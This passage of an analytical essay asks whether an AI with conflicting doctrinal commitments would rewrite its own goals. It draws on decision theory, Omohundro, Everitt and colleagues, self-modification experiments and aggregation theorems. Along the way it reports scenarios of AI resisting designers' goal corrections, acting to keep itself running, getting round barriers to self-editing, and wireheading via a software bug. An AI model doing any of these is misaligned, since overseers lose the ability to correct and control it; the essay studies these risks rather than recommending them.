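*Let's look for coherence theorems* turns the disputed claim into a precise conjecture: in any game with one player and possibly endless turns, every strategy that doesn't maximize expected utility is dominated. It then disproves the conjecture with a game in which the player may pass or pick a whole number. The player loses if the number matches a hidden one, and wins otherwise. Passing isn't dominated, because any number the player picks could be the hidden one. But passing can't maximize expected utility, because there are infinitely many numbers, and whatever the player believes, some number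 is unlikely enough to match that picking it is better than passing.

The outcomes in this game have a full ranking, with winning best and losing worst, so the conjecture fails even without gaps. But the counterexample needs an unlimited supply of numbers, and a government choosing between treaties has nothing comparable. The conjecture holds for games where only the first turn matters, and the post leaves open whether it holds for games with a fixed maximum length. One commenter expects undominated strategies to come close to maximizing utility in richer environments, at least if the agent's preferences are simple compared with its world, but nobody in the discussion offers a proof.

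Wentworth and Lorell later published a small theorem in *A simple toy coherence theorem* (2024). In their setting, the current state and the agent's action determine the next state, and only the final state has value. This leaves little room for a gap because each final state has a single value. A commenter adds that an outsider may be able to describe an agent as maximizing utility even if the agent doesn't work that way internally. The theorem may therefore help describe agents with a full ranking, but it doesn't show that the treaty AI would acquire one.

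### How strong the pressure is

Training could fill a preferential gap before the AI faced a loss. Developers often align models using people's choices between two answers. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) criticizes such data because it generally doesn't let people report that they can't compare the two. A model trained on forced choices between sovereignty and internationalism might learn a ranking that isn't in the doctrine and that the people making the choices didn't intend.

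*Revealed Rationality* (2026) describes tests by Tak and colleagues that found widespread violations of the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms in current models, though models that reasoned for longer did considerably better. If that trend continues, more capable models may have fewer preferential gaps even if no one exploits those gaps. But satisfying the axioms wouldn't determine whether a model put sovereignty or internationalism first.

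Avoidable losses put less pressure on a doctrine held as a gap than on one held as a cycle. The treaty AI can protect itself by remembering what it has turned down, without ever acting against a preference. The AI with the cycle of industrial policies can protect itself only by acting against a preference, binding itself, or changing its preferences. Gustafsson's argument against cycles also doesn't assume completeness, so it would survive even if Thornley is right about gaps.

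An AI that held both conflicts in these forms would therefore have more reason to resolve the one between growth and class aims first, though not because economic policy is more important than foreign policy. The order could be reversed if the AI applied the cautious rule to industry and let framing decide its advice on treaties.

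## Whether an agent that can rewrite itself would remove the conflict

An AI that could edit its own goals could stop these losses by deleting one of the preferences that cause them. Whether it would do so is a question of *reflective stability*. A property of an agent is reflectively stable if the agent would keep it when able to change itself. For example, the conflict between market growth and class aims is reflectively stable if an AI that holds both commitments and can rewrite either would leave both alone.

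### The argument that agents repair themselves

In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that almost every sufficiently powerful AI would rewrite itself to remove circular preferences. The argument, in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), starts from the fact that nearly any goal takes time, energy and materials, which circular preferences use up without bringing the agent anything it values. An agent that notices this waste can change its own software to remove the cause and do better for the rest of its existence. If it kept doing this, it would end up maximizing expected utility.

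An agent that can rewrite itself wouldn't need to meet an exploiter to find the conflict. In an earlier talk, *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007), Omohundro describes a bird that mistook its reflection in a car bumper for a rival and attacked it every day for a month. Evolution would remove the habit only if birds met many such bumpers, because it corrects only the faults that actual situations expose. A self-improving AI could search for faults that no situation had exposed yet, so it might find the cycle among policies A, B and D before any consulting firm did.

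Omohundro says the agent removes its irrationalities only "if it is not too expensive in terms of resources". A later essay, *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), explains why using those resources would often be worthwhile. An agent uses resources once to become more efficient and benefits for as long as it exists, so it gains most by improving early.

*Let's talk about "Convergent Rationality"*, an online essay on whether intelligent systems tend to become more rational, objects that Omohundro's argument assumes an AI that is already somewhat rational. This seems right, since an agent needs some rationality even to meet AI Impacts' conditions for change, such as detecting the problem.

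Omohundro also expects AIs to protect their goals. A robot whose only goal is winning at chess would resist a change that made it care about checkers too, because it would then play less chess. Repairing faults and protecting goals are compatible for an agent with one consistent goal, but they can require opposite things of an AI with conflicting commitments. The AI's preference for D over A looks like a fault to repair, because it is part of a cycle that wastes money, but it also looks like a goal to protect, because it expresses the AI's class aims.

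### When an agent keeps the goals it has

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) works out mathematically when an agent would protect its goals. In the paper's model, the agent chooses at each step both an action and the utility function it will use from the next step on. The paper compares three kinds of agent.

| Agent | Judges the future by | Expects its later choices to follow | Result |
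|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The goals it will have then | Either its present or its later goals | Rewrites its goals so that everything counts as a success |
| Ignorant | Its present goals | Its present goals | Doesn't care whether it rewrites itself, so may do so by accident |
| Realistic | Its present goals | The goals it will have then | Makes only harmless changes |

A realistic agent values an action *a* as follows:

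Q(a) = E[u(next step) + γ × V(later steps)]

E is the expected value, u is the agent's present utility function, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later steps count for less. V is the value, as measured by u, of everything the agent will do afterwards, even if its goals have changed by then.

Suppose an AI cares only about market growth, so the private-led policy A is worth 10 a year to it and the state-led policy D is worth 1. With γ at 0.9, keeping its goals and choosing A every year is worth 10 + 9 + 8.1 + ... = 100. If it rewrote itself to care only about class aims, it would choose D every year. By its present goals, that is worth only 10, so it keeps them.

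A hedonistic AI would behave very differently. Everitt and colleagues imagine a chess program that exploits a bug in its text interface to give itself full marks whatever happens on the board. Such an AI could remove a doctrine's conflict by counting every policy as a complete success for both growth and workers. Its goals would then be perfectly coherent, but it would have no reason to promote growth or help workers.

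Everitt and colleagues proved that every later version of a realistic agent keeps choosing the actions that are best by the original utility function. The agent can still change itself in ways that don't affect the quality of its choices, such as making its code run faster. The proof assumes that the agent knows what each change would do to its later behaviour, which a real system might not know.

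Officials might not welcome this stability, because a realistic agent also resists its designers' attempts to correct a badly chosen goal. If the Party amended its constitution at the 2027 congress, an AI that pursued the 2022 text as its own goal would have a reason to resist the update.

### An agent with no single standard

The proof doesn't cover an AI with conflicting commitments, because Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent starts with one utility function, and the AI with the cycle has none. The argument below applies their realistic agent to that AI, and is an inference, not a result from the literature.

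The AI can break the cycle by giving up one preference, and its choice decides whether A, B or D comes first. A realistic AI would use its present preferences to compare the futures these three repairs lead to. Because those preferences are circular, it prefers putting A first to putting B first, B first to D first, and D first to A first, so for every repair there is another it prefers.

The AI can rule out one repair by comparing each with doing nothing. Suppose A is in force, and doing nothing means going once round the circle and ending with A and a budget of 97. The AI prefers two repairs to this: the one that favours A, which leaves it with A and 100, and the one that favours D, which leaves it with D and 99. The repair that favours B leaves it with B and 99, which it likes less than doing nothing, provided the difference in money is small enough. If it considers only the two repairs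 that beat doing nothing, it chooses D.

The policy in force at the start determines the outcome, as it did when the AI foresaw the exploiter's offers, although that policy has no special standing in the doctrine.

The repair would probably last, because an AI with a full ranking has a single standard, and the result for realistic agents then applies. An AI that had settled on D would reject a later rewrite that favoured A for the same reason that the growth-only AI rejected class aims. A conflicted AI might therefore be easy to push in any direction until it repaired itself, and very hard to change after that.

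The treaty AI, by contrast, had a preferential gap. It had no preference between staying outside a health treaty and joining it. It could rewrite itself to put sovereignty first or internationalism first. Neither change would make it act against a preference it already has, so it has no strong objection to either. But if it already avoids losses by remembering what it has turned down, it also gains nothing here from either change. The gap is reflectively stable only in a weak sense, since the AI has no reason to remove or protect it. A minor consideration, such as wanting simpler code, could decide whether the AI keeps it.

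### Whether a loss is a reason to change

Losing money may not give an incoherent agent a reason to reform. The AI lost 3 because it judged each of three policy changes to be worth 1. Three of its preferences favored those trades, and only its preference for more money over less counts against the result. It isn't clear why that preference should override the other three.

The puzzle gets worse if the AI uses different exchange rates in different contexts. Suppose it sometimes treats a point of class aims as worth one point of growth, and at other times as worth two. It starts with a policy that scores 6 on both. At the first rate, it is indifferent to trading 2 points of growth for 2 of class aims, which leaves growth at 4 and class aims at 8. At the second rate, it is indifferent to trading those 2 points of class aims for 4 of growth, which leaves growth at 8 and class aims at 6. It has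 now treated the original policy as exactly as good as one with 2 more points of growth and the same class aims. By repeating such trades in one direction or the other, it could come to treat almost any two results as equal. It could then justify making its preferences less coherent as easily as making them more coherent.

One answer is that the AI can compare the results directly. Given a choice between A with 100 and A with 97, it prefers A with 100. That favours reform if the AI trusts direct comparisons more than conclusions it reaches through a chain of trades. Doing so is natural, but the AI's preferences don't require it. People do seem to become more coherent over time, so there may be a practical pressure that the formal arguments don't cover.

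Adam Bales's *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* questions a different step. It argues that advanced AI need not avoid every kind of exploitation, so we can't infer from its abilities alone that it will act like an expected-utility maximizer. This weakens Omohundro's conclusion more than the argument behind it. A capable AI would presumably deal with large, likely losses, but it might never deal with a loss that required a government willing to change its industrial policy three times, a patient exploiter and an unusual series of offers.

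### Reasons to leave a conflict in place

Even an AI that regretted the losses might keep the conflict. The most general reason is that rewriting goals is dangerous for the agent that does it. Omohundro points out that a subtle change to an AI's goals could make it behave badly, by its present standards, for its entire future. An AI trying to remove one preference about industrial policy might weaken its concern for workers everywhere. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, Salib (2026) rejects the idea that AIs will generally seek to improve themselves. Salib treats an AI's "fears" and "goals" as shorthand for how a system that pursues objectives would act, and the danger here can be understood in the same way, without assuming that an AI feels anything.

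Locking in a policy or remembering the options it has turned down might also protect the AI from most of the losses, with less effort and without changing its goals.

Some odd preferences are useful because others know about them. Omohundro credits Carl Shulman with the observation that an agent might add a visible taste for retribution to its utility function to deter attacks. An AI with a contradictory doctrine could have a similar reason to keep one of its conflicting goals. If private companies believe that the AI will recommend nationalizing any industry that treats workers badly, even if that would slow growth, they may treat workers better. An AI that made its preferences coherent by putting growth first would lose that influence.

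Ambiguity also has political uses, because officials who favour markets and officials who favour workers can both support a doctrine that ranks neither first. An AI that depended on both groups to keep it running might see a clear ranking as a risk. This is speculation, but the German Social Democrats' decision to leave Marx's theory unchanged is a similar case.

Finally, developers could prevent the AI from editing its goals. Omohundro doubts that such barriers would hold for long, since an intelligent system would treat them as problems to solve, perhaps by building another program without the restriction. But his argument applies only to an AI that already has a strong reason to change its goals, and having to get around a barrier makes the change harder.

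### Which conflicts would be worth removing first

If repair has a cost, an AI should repair the most expensive conflicts first. None of the sources sets out a rule for this, but we can infer one from Omohundro's point that an improvement costs something once and pays off over a lifetime. Removing a conflict is worthwhile when

n × L × T > C + p × H

On the left, n is the number of times a year the AI meets the conflict, L is the loss each time, and T is the number of years it expects to keep operating. On the right, C is the effort of working out and testing the revision, p is the chance that the revision damages the AI's other goals, and H is the harm if it does.

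Suppose an AI expects to operate for ten years. A revision takes 500 worth of effort to work out and has a 1% chance of doing 50,000 worth of harm, so the right-hand side comes to 1,000. Two conflicts each do 3 worth of harm whenever the AI meets them. It meets one 1,000 times a year, in reviews of investment projects, and the other once a decade, in treaty negotiations.

| | Project reviews | Treaty negotiations |
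|---|---|---|
| Times a year | 1,000 | 0.1 |
| Loss each time | 3 | 3 |
| Loss over ten years | 30,000 | 3 |
| Cost of revision | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Worth removing? | Yes, after four months | No |

The frequent conflict causes 10,000 times as much loss as the rare one. The treaty conflict would be worth removing only if more than 1,000 were at stake in a single negotiation. That could easily happen, since a bad decision during an epidemic might do far more harm than a thousand small errors in project reviews. So the test favours removing everyday conflicts only when the losses are of similar size.

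The form of the conflict also matters. A cycle can cause a loss each time the AI goes round it, so removing a cycle in project reviews would be a high priority. If the cycle comes from framing, the AI may be able to remove it easily by always comparing all three policies at once. If it comes from a rule with a threshold, such as pursuing growth unless workers would lose too much, the AI has to change the rule, which is riskier.

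Filling a gap is usually less urgent than fixing a cycle, because an AI that remembers its earlier choices can avoid the loss from a gap without revising anything. But an AI without memory that met 1,000 gaps a year, tossed a coin at each choice and lost 3 units one time in four would lose about 750 units a year, far more than it would lose from a cycle it met once a decade. Such an AI could have reason to fill the gaps first, though for most systems adding memory would be easier.

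A conflict in wording does no harm if it never affects a choice. An AI that follows Deng and values markets only as a means to socialism can leave both sentences in the doctrine, however badly they seem to fit together. The wording can matter, though, when several copies of an AI share a budget. Two copies that learned different translations of the class-struggle sentence, for instance, could approve and then reverse the same project. Omohundro notes that conflict between rational parts often produces an irrational whole. The copies would then have a reason to agree on a reading, and resolving the conflict in wording would become a higher priority.

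The order could change once outsiders learned about the conflicts. Omohundro expects adversaries to look for an agent's irrationalities and concentrate on them. A petitioner who discovered a profitable cycle in treaty policy wouldn't wait ten years to use it, so n isn't fixed. An AI that anticipated this would give more weight to conflicts that outsiders could easily trigger.

The test's weakness, which is hard to avoid, is that it adds up losses in a single unit. A single unit works for wasted money, which is bad for both growth and workers. It works less well when a choice advances one commitment at the expense of the other, because the AI would need an exchange rate between them and the doctrine doesn't supply one. The test also doesn't determine which preference the AI would give up.

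### Asking a model whether to remove a cycle

Researchers have begun to test how language models respond to conflicts in their own preferences. In an early experiment, Lucassen, Henry and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment*, used the card game Dominion, in which players build a deck by choosing cards. They drew 50 random sets of six cards and asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 which card in each pair they would rather have. They searched the answers for cycles and asked the model whether it wanted to remove each one. They worded this question in six ways, three of which asked about keeping the cycle instead.

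GPT-4 had fewer cycles than GPT-3.5-turbo and, unlike that model, chose to remove every one it saw, however the question was asked. Both models' choices reflected the basic value of the cards. They nearly always preferred a card to a strictly worse one, although GPT-3.5-turbo got one pair wrong 11 times out of 100.

Both models are now far behind the best, so the result is mainly of historical interest. It fits Omohundro's expectation that more capable systems will be less likely to tolerate cycles. But the models only answered a question. They didn't rewrite anything, use resources on a revision or experience its consequences.

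The cards also differ from a doctrine in that a player wants them in order to win. A cycle among them is therefore a mistake about what helps to win, and the player can correct it by thinking about the game. A doctrine that values both growth and class aims may not contain a further goal that could settle conflicts between them. An AI that treated both as means to common prosperity would be more like the card player.

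Lucassen and colleagues were mainly interested in how a model might come to question its goals at all. They think a system that can carry out long projects has to be able to step back from a plan that isn't working. If it learns to do this very generally, it may eventually question its highest goals too. To look for early signs of this, they had models start solving quadratic equations by factoring, chose equations that were difficult to factor, and interrupted the models to ask whether they should try a different method. GPT-4 became noticeably more likely to answer yes shortly before it switched methods, but GPT-3.5-turbo did not.

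This suggests how an AI could discover a conflict in a doctrine without losing any money. It might draft a settlement for a strike, find that every draft violates one of its commitments, and look for the reason. It would then notice conflicts that block its work sooner than conflicts that only cause waste. If so, the order in which it repaired them would depend on both whether they block its work and how much they waste.

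### Letting models rewrite their own instructions

*When LLMs Modify Themselves* (Stroganov, November 2026) reports 54 runs in which models rewrote their own system prompts, the standing instructions that a model reads before a conversation. Each model started with an empty prompt. It could draft a new one, test it in conversations with a copy of itself, and either adopt it or declare that it had finished. Some models had no assigned goal, while others had the task of making themselves happier, or better in whatever sense they chose. Most runs had a limit of 20 rounds. The table gives the number of runs, out of three, in which each model decided to stop.

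| Model | No assigned goal | Become happier | Become better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Grok-4 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| All models, out of 18 | 15 | 9 | 7 |

Whether a run ended depended more on the model than on the instruction, though the instruction also mattered, especially for Grok-4 and GPT-5.1. There were only three runs per cell. Stroganov let one GPT-4o run continue for 101 rounds without it ending. If this pattern carries over to goals, one AI might make a few changes to its doctrine and stop, while another with the same doctrine and the same power to revise it might never settle.

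Many of the revisions didn't improve the models' answers. Stroganov reused questions from the models' own prompt tests to generate new answers under the old and new prompts, then had a judge compare the answers blind. For GPT-4o, the judge couldn't reliably tell the answers apart in any of 20 comparisons. GPT-5.1's new prompts did worse than the old ones eight times and better three times. Claude Opus 4.5's new prompts did better in seven of ten comparisons. None of the models allowed for chance differences between versions, although each typically relied on a single conversation per test. Omohundro's argument assumes that an agent can recognize its own improvements, and most of these models couldn't do that reliably.

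In one of its happiness runs, Gemini-3 Pro revised itself in something close to a cycle. It gave itself a new persona in each round and criticized the one before. It became a "Weaver", then decided that a finished tapestry is dead and became a "Gardener", then decided that gardening was a burden. The same few personas came back every four or five rounds. These weren't preferences about policy, and nobody asked Gemini to rank the personas. But the run shows that an agent that can rewrite itself won't necessarily progress towards a settled set of goals. An AI could similarly revise its doctrine towards growth, notice the harm to workers, revise it towards class aims, notice the harm to growth, and start again.

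In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 instead cut its prompt from 269 words to eight: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together." The first phrase is a small priority rule, since it puts one value above another. In 22 of the 54 runs, the model dropped at least one of four common groups of value words (honesty, helpfulness, safety and uncertainty) after including it in an earlier version. A model could likewise drop a commitment in a doctrine because it was tidying its instructions, not because it had noticed a conflict. But Stroganov compared the wording of the prompts, and a model can keep a value after deleting the word for it.

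None of these runs began with a conflict, because each prompt started empty and the models chose which values to write down. The models also kept everything they had learned in training, so rewriting a prompt is closer to changing one's stated principles than to changing one's preferences.

### Letting agents revise values they were assigned

A second study from November 2026 did start with assigned values. In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026) gave coding agents a short value statement and had them improve a program over 15 sessions. The statements came from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of human values, which sets openness to change against conservation, and self-enhancement against self-transcendence. For example, an agent with the openness statement would prefer bold changes to the program over small, safe ones.

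The values stayed fixed in most of the experiments. For one task, a programming-contest problem about drawing a polygon, Liang and colleagues also let agents edit their values in every session. They ran each version ten times with Claude Opus 5.

| Assigned values | Average score, values fixed | Average score, values open to revision |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | 571,927 | 557,242 |
| Self-transcendence | 559,474 | 548,128 |
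| None | 550,220 | 552,375 |
| Self-enhancement | 546,739 | 540,794 |
| Conservation | 511,544 | 536,851 |

The scores moved towards the middle, and the gap between the best and worst fell by about two thirds. Only the fall for openness and the rise for conservation were statistically significant. Liang and colleagues didn't measure whether the agents' values also became more moderate. In a preliminary reading, most of the revised statements had become highly specific to the task, and they tended to grow to several times their original length. Two agents could get similar scores because both had filled their statements with advice about polygons, even if their general outlooks remained far apart.

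If the same happened to a doctrine, an AI might keep both its growth and class aims and add rules for particular industries and cases until few decisions depended on the two general commitments. That would remove many conflicts in practice while leaving the original sentences in place, much as the Party limits its commitments by sector and period. It would also make the AI's doctrine longer and harder for an outsider to check.

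Again, the agents didn't have the problem that a doctrine creates, because each received only one of the two values, openness and conservation, that Schwartz's theory treats as opposites. They also had a test score to improve, which gave them an outside measure of whether a revision had worked, though the falling scores for openness suggest that they used it imperfectly. An AI that had to choose between sovereignty and internationalism wouldn't have such a score unless someone decided in advance how much each was worth.

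Researchers could adapt this set-up fairly easily by giving an agent both market growth and class aims, letting it edit the statement between sessions, and having it repeatedly decide on policies A, B and D under a shared budget. Some agents would meet the conflict a thousand times and others only once, and some would have to pay for each revision. If the order-of-repair test is right, agents that meet the conflict often should revise sooner, and a higher price should delay revision. Starting agents with different policies in force would also show whether the status quo determines which commitment they give up.

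## Ways of resolving the conflict and the different policies they produce

An AI that decides to remove the conflict between market growth and class aims still has to choose a method, and different methods lead to different industrial policies. The examples reuse the earlier illustrative scores for growth and class aims, in that order: the private-led policy A scores (10, 0), the mixed policy B scores (6, 6), and the state-led policy D scores (1, 10). The methods come from work on groups of people, rival moral theories and the goals of AI systems, so it is an inference that they also apply to a doctrine.

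### Settling one comparison at a time

The AI could settle one pair of policies at a time and never revise an answer. *Incomplete Preferences and Learning over a Finite Choice Set* (Abul Naga and Papi, 2019) describes a person who at first can't compare any of the options and gradually learns to. If each new preference is consistent with all the earlier ones, the person eventually ranks all the options. There are n! ways to rank n options without ties, so three policies have 6 possible rankings and four have 24.

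The order of the questions matters under this method. Suppose the AI follows the framing rule, so that its separate answers to the investment ministry and the trade union would form a cycle. If it sticks to its first two answers, they determine the third.

| Question that comes last | Answers already given | Resulting ranking |
|---|---|---|
| D or A | A over B, B over D | A, B, D |
| A or B | B over D, D over A | B, D, A |
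| B or D | D over A, A over B | D, A, B |

These are the three rankings that break the cycle at one link, and each has a different winner. An official who wanted private-led industry would only need to make sure the union's question came last.

### Putting one commitment first

If growth has lexical priority, the ranking is A, B, D. If class aims have priority, it is D, B, A. The mixed policy doesn't rank first in either case, because it isn't the best policy for either commitment.

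Setting a minimum score on class aims can make B win. The AI could reject any policy below the minimum and then choose the remaining policy with the most growth. With a minimum of 0 it would choose A, with a minimum above 0 and up to 6 it would choose B, and with a higher minimum, D. Unlike the earlier threshold on how much workers could lose in a change of policy, a fixed minimum never creates a cycle, because the AI checks each policy separately.

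### Weighing the commitments

The AI could also give each commitment a weight and add up the results. Harsanyi's theorem, from 1955, shows that under certain conditions an agent that combines several rankings has to do this. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain the theorem for a society made up of individuals. With commitments in place of individuals, the conditions are:

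- Each commitment ranks lotteries in a way that satisfies the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.
- The AI's overall ranking satisfies the same axioms.
- The AI respects agreement. If one lottery is at least as good as another by both commitments, the AI ranks it at least as high, and if it is also better by one of them, the AI ranks it higher.

It follows that the AI ranks policies by a weighted sum of the two utilities, with both weights above zero. *A fungibility theorem* draws a similar conclusion about a single agent with several values of its own.

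The industrial policies can illustrate the proof. Let V be the AI's overall value for a policy, on a scale where (0, 0) is worth 0 and (10, 10) is worth 10. Assume that the scores are utilities, so that, judged by growth alone, a guaranteed 6 is as good as a 60% chance of 10 and a 40% chance of 0.

Consider two coin tosses. One is between B and a policy that scores (0, 0). The other is between policies that score (6, 0) and (0, 6). In both tosses, growth has an even chance of being 6 or 0, and so do class aims. Neither commitment favours either toss, so the AI has to be indifferent between them, which means that

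V(6, 6) = V(6, 0) + V(0, 6)

The policy that scores (6, 0) is also exactly as good as a 60% chance of (10, 0), because class aims are 0 either way. Its value is therefore 0.6 × V(10, 0). By the same reasoning, the value of (0, 6) is 0.6 × V(0, 10), so

V(B) = 0.6 × V(10, 0) + 0.6 × V(0, 10)

The coin-toss argument also shows that V(10, 0) and V(0, 10) add up to 10. If we call the first 10w and the second 10(1 − w), the value of any policy is

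V = w × growth + (1 − w) × class aims

The proof uses policies that may not exist, such as one that scores (6, 0). Gustafsson and Kowalczyk accept this because a theory can cover merely possible cases.

The theorem doesn't fix w, the weight on growth. Since A scores (10, 0), its overall value is 10w, so choosing w amounts to deciding how good A is overall. An official who asked the AI to evaluate A would be asking for a number that the theorem doesn't determine.

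For the three policies, the formula gives 10w for A, 6 for B and 10 − 9w for D.

| Weight on growth (w) | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Below 4/9 (about 0.44) | D, B, A |
| Between 4/9 and 10/19 (about 0.53) | B, D, A |
| Between 10/19 and 0.6 | B, A, D |
| Above 0.6 | A, B, D |

Only four of the six strict rankings appear, because B never comes last. A coin toss between A and D averages 5.5 for growth and 5 for class aims. B scores higher on both, so an AI that respects agreement must prefer B to the toss. It couldn't do that if it preferred both A and D to B.

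This rules out one of the three rankings that break the cycle at one link. If the AI gives up its preference for B over D, it gets the ranking D, A, B, which no weights produce. The self-repairing AI that started under policy A would have chosen this ranking. It would then prefer a coin toss between A and D over B, although both commitments favour B over the toss. Its repair would remove the cycle but leave this fault, which it might notice once it had to choose under uncertainty.

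Coherence therefore rules out two rankings, but any of the three policies can still rank first. The range of weights that favours B is fairly narrow. If the AI raised its weight on growth from 0.43 to 0.61, it would switch from state-led to private-led industry.

### When the theorem's conditions fail

Lexical priority violates continuity, one of the four axioms, so it isn't a weighted sum. But with only these three policies, it gives the same ranking as a weight on growth above 0.6 or below 4/9, depending on which goal comes first. The two methods would differ if we added the earlier example of a policy that scored 9.9 on growth and 10 on class aims. A weighted sum would choose that policy over A unless the weight on growth was above 0.99.

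An AI might not respect agreement perfectly either. Nascimento (2025), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, proves that small departures make little difference. The agent's overall utility differs from some weighted sum by at most half the limit on how far it can depart from agreement. With equal weights, B is worth 6 and D is worth 5.5, so B would still rank higher as long as that limit was below 0.5.

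A larger problem is that the condition about agreement excludes other goals. Harsanyi wanted moral judgments to depend only on individuals, not on the separate interests of a "superindividual state", but a party doctrine could well include such interests. If the AI also cared about the Party's hold on power, it would need a third scale and a third weight, and B could then come last.

The AI could also keep some gaps in its preferences. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon, in *Harsanyi’s Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, extend the theorem to agents with such gaps and find that these agents combine rankings by a set of weighted rules instead of a single one. Suppose the AI considers every weight on growth from 0.3 to 0.5 acceptable, and prefers one policy to another only when it ranks higher under all of these weights. It would prefer both B and D to A but have no preference between B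 and D. This partial resolution would be enough to reject private-led industry.

### What equal weight means

If a doctrine doesn't rank its commitments, one option is to weight them equally. With w at 0.5, the values are 5 for A, 6 for B and 5.5 for D, so B wins. But scoring class aims from 0 to 20 instead of 0 to 10 would double their influence and could change which policy wins.

| Policy | Original scores | Average | Class scores doubled | Average |
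|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 0 | 5 | 10, 0 | 5 |
| B | 6, 6 | **6** | 6, 12 | 9 |
| D | 1, 10 | 5.5 | 1, 20 | **10.5** |

Now D wins, although the policies haven't changed. Doubling the class scale has the same effect as lowering the weight on growth to one third. Neither scale is wrong, because the unit of a utility scale is arbitrary. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that we can build the weights into the scales and then add the numbers. An instruction to treat growth and class aims equally therefore has no definite meaning until someone decides how much growth is equivalent to a given improvement for workers.

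Harsanyi thought that agents who meet the conditions must act as if they had made such comparisons, even if they lack the facts to support them. An AI might therefore trade off growth against class aims at a rate that neither the Party nor the AI's developers chose. Officials could later infer the rate from the AI's decisions.

One way to avoid an arbitrary unit is to stretch each scale so that the gap between the best and worst available policies is the same for both commitments. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, discuss methods like this for an agent that doesn't know which moral theory is right. They warn that an option nobody would choose can change the result.

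In the industrial policy example, growth scores run from 1 to 10 and class-aim scores from 0 to 10. If the AI rescales both to run from 0 to 1 and adds them, A and D each get 1 and B gets about 1.16, so B wins. Now add policy E, a crackdown on unions that scores (5, −10). E is worse than both A and B on both commitments, but it widens the class-aim range to −10 to 10, which halves the rescaled differences between A, B and D on class aims. A now gets 1.5, B about 1.36 and D 1, so A wins. A company that wanted private-led industry could propose the crackdown just to make A win.

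Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest rescaling only over options that no alternative beats on every count, which would exclude E. The result would still depend on which serious options were available.

### Bargaining between the commitments

Rescaling tries to be fair in how it chooses the units. Bargaining, as *comparing utilities* explains, tries to be fair in how it chooses between the outcomes. The standard rule comes from the mathematician John Nash. Each party has a fallback, which is what it gets if there is no agreement. The rule excludes any option that leaves a party below its fallback, and then chooses the option with the highest product of the parties' gains:

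(growth − fallback growth) × (class aims − fallback class aims)

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt apply this rule to one agent by treating its moral theories as the parties. An AI could treat its two commitments the same way.

| Fallback | A | B | D | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 10 × 0 = 0 | 6 × 6 = 36 | 1 × 10 = 10 | B |
| (0, 5.5) | Excluded | 6 × 0.5 = 3 | 1 × 4.5 = 4.5 | D |

The second fallback might represent a country whose labour laws would protect workers fairly well even if the AI recommended nothing. B then adds almost nothing for workers, so D wins despite producing little growth.

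Changing the units doesn't change the winner, since doubling the class scale, for example, doubles every product. But the AI does need a fallback, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find no obvious fact that would determine it, because the bargaining inside a single agent is only a metaphor. The possibilities they consider include the worst available score for each commitment, which is (1, 0) here, and the average result of letting one commitment, picked at random, decide, which is (5.5, 5) if both are equally likely. B wins with either fallback.

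Another possibility is the policy already in force, but then bargaining never changes anything, and whoever chose the first policy has in effect chosen the final one. If A is in force, any move reduces growth. If D is in force, any move hurts workers, and if B is in force, any move sets back one of the commitments.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also let the parties agree on a lottery between policies. With a fallback of (0, 5.5), a lottery with about a 46% chance of B and a 54% chance of D is better than either policy alone, because the product of the average gains is higher, at 8.8. They doubt this is a good feature, since people who want a compromise usually wouldn't be just as happy with a coin toss between extremes. An official who asked for an industrial strategy probably wouldn't be just as happy with a lottery either.

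An AI that preferred the lottery to both B and D would violate independence, so it wouldn't be maximizing expected utility. Its individual choices could still look as if they maximized a weighted sum. According to *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, any outcome that the parties couldn't unanimously improve on maximizes some weighted sum, apart from ties. B, which wins when the fallback is (0, 0), is best if the weight on growth is between 4/9 and 0.6, and D, which wins when the fallback is (0, 5.5), is best if that weight is below 4/9. An observer who inferred the AI's weights from one decision could therefore mispredict the next if the fallback had changed.

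The result can also depend on how the AI divides up its decisions. In an example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, an agent has to choose between killing one person and letting two die, and also between giving money to homeless people and using it to reduce the risk of human extinction. Under one moral theory, the choice about money matters most, and under the other, the choice about killing does. If the agent models the theories as bargaining over each choice separately, it tosses a coin for each. If it models them as bargaining over both choices together, it follows each theory on the choice that matters most under that theory. An AI could similarly recommend different policies depending on whether a ministry asked about one industry at a time or all of them at once.

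Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that a weighted approach is better than bargaining. But bargaining has an advantage when a doctrine provides no exchange rate, as long as the government can agree on what would happen without a bargain.

### Absorbing both commitments into a broader one

All these methods keep growth and class aims as separate goals. Richard Ngo's *Value systematization* (2023) describes how an agent might instead replace its goals, by coming to see its existing values as special cases of a simpler and broader one. Ngo compares this to physics, where Newton's mechanics turned out to be a special case of general relativity. Someone with many separate worries about damage to nature may become an environmentalist in the same way. Utilitarians go much further and reinterpret most of their moral intuitions as concern for welfare.

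An AI could reinterpret both commitments as ways of building national strength, because growth pays for industry and contented workers keep it running. Or it could treat both as parts of productive development, with class aims as a way to raise workers' output. Policies would get new scores under the broader value, and these wouldn't have to be a mixture of the old ones. The last two columns below are again only illustrative, and F is a new policy that puts arms industries first.

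| Policy | Growth | Class aims | National strength | Productive development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 5 | **9** |
| B | 6 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| D | 1 | 10 | 6 | 3 |
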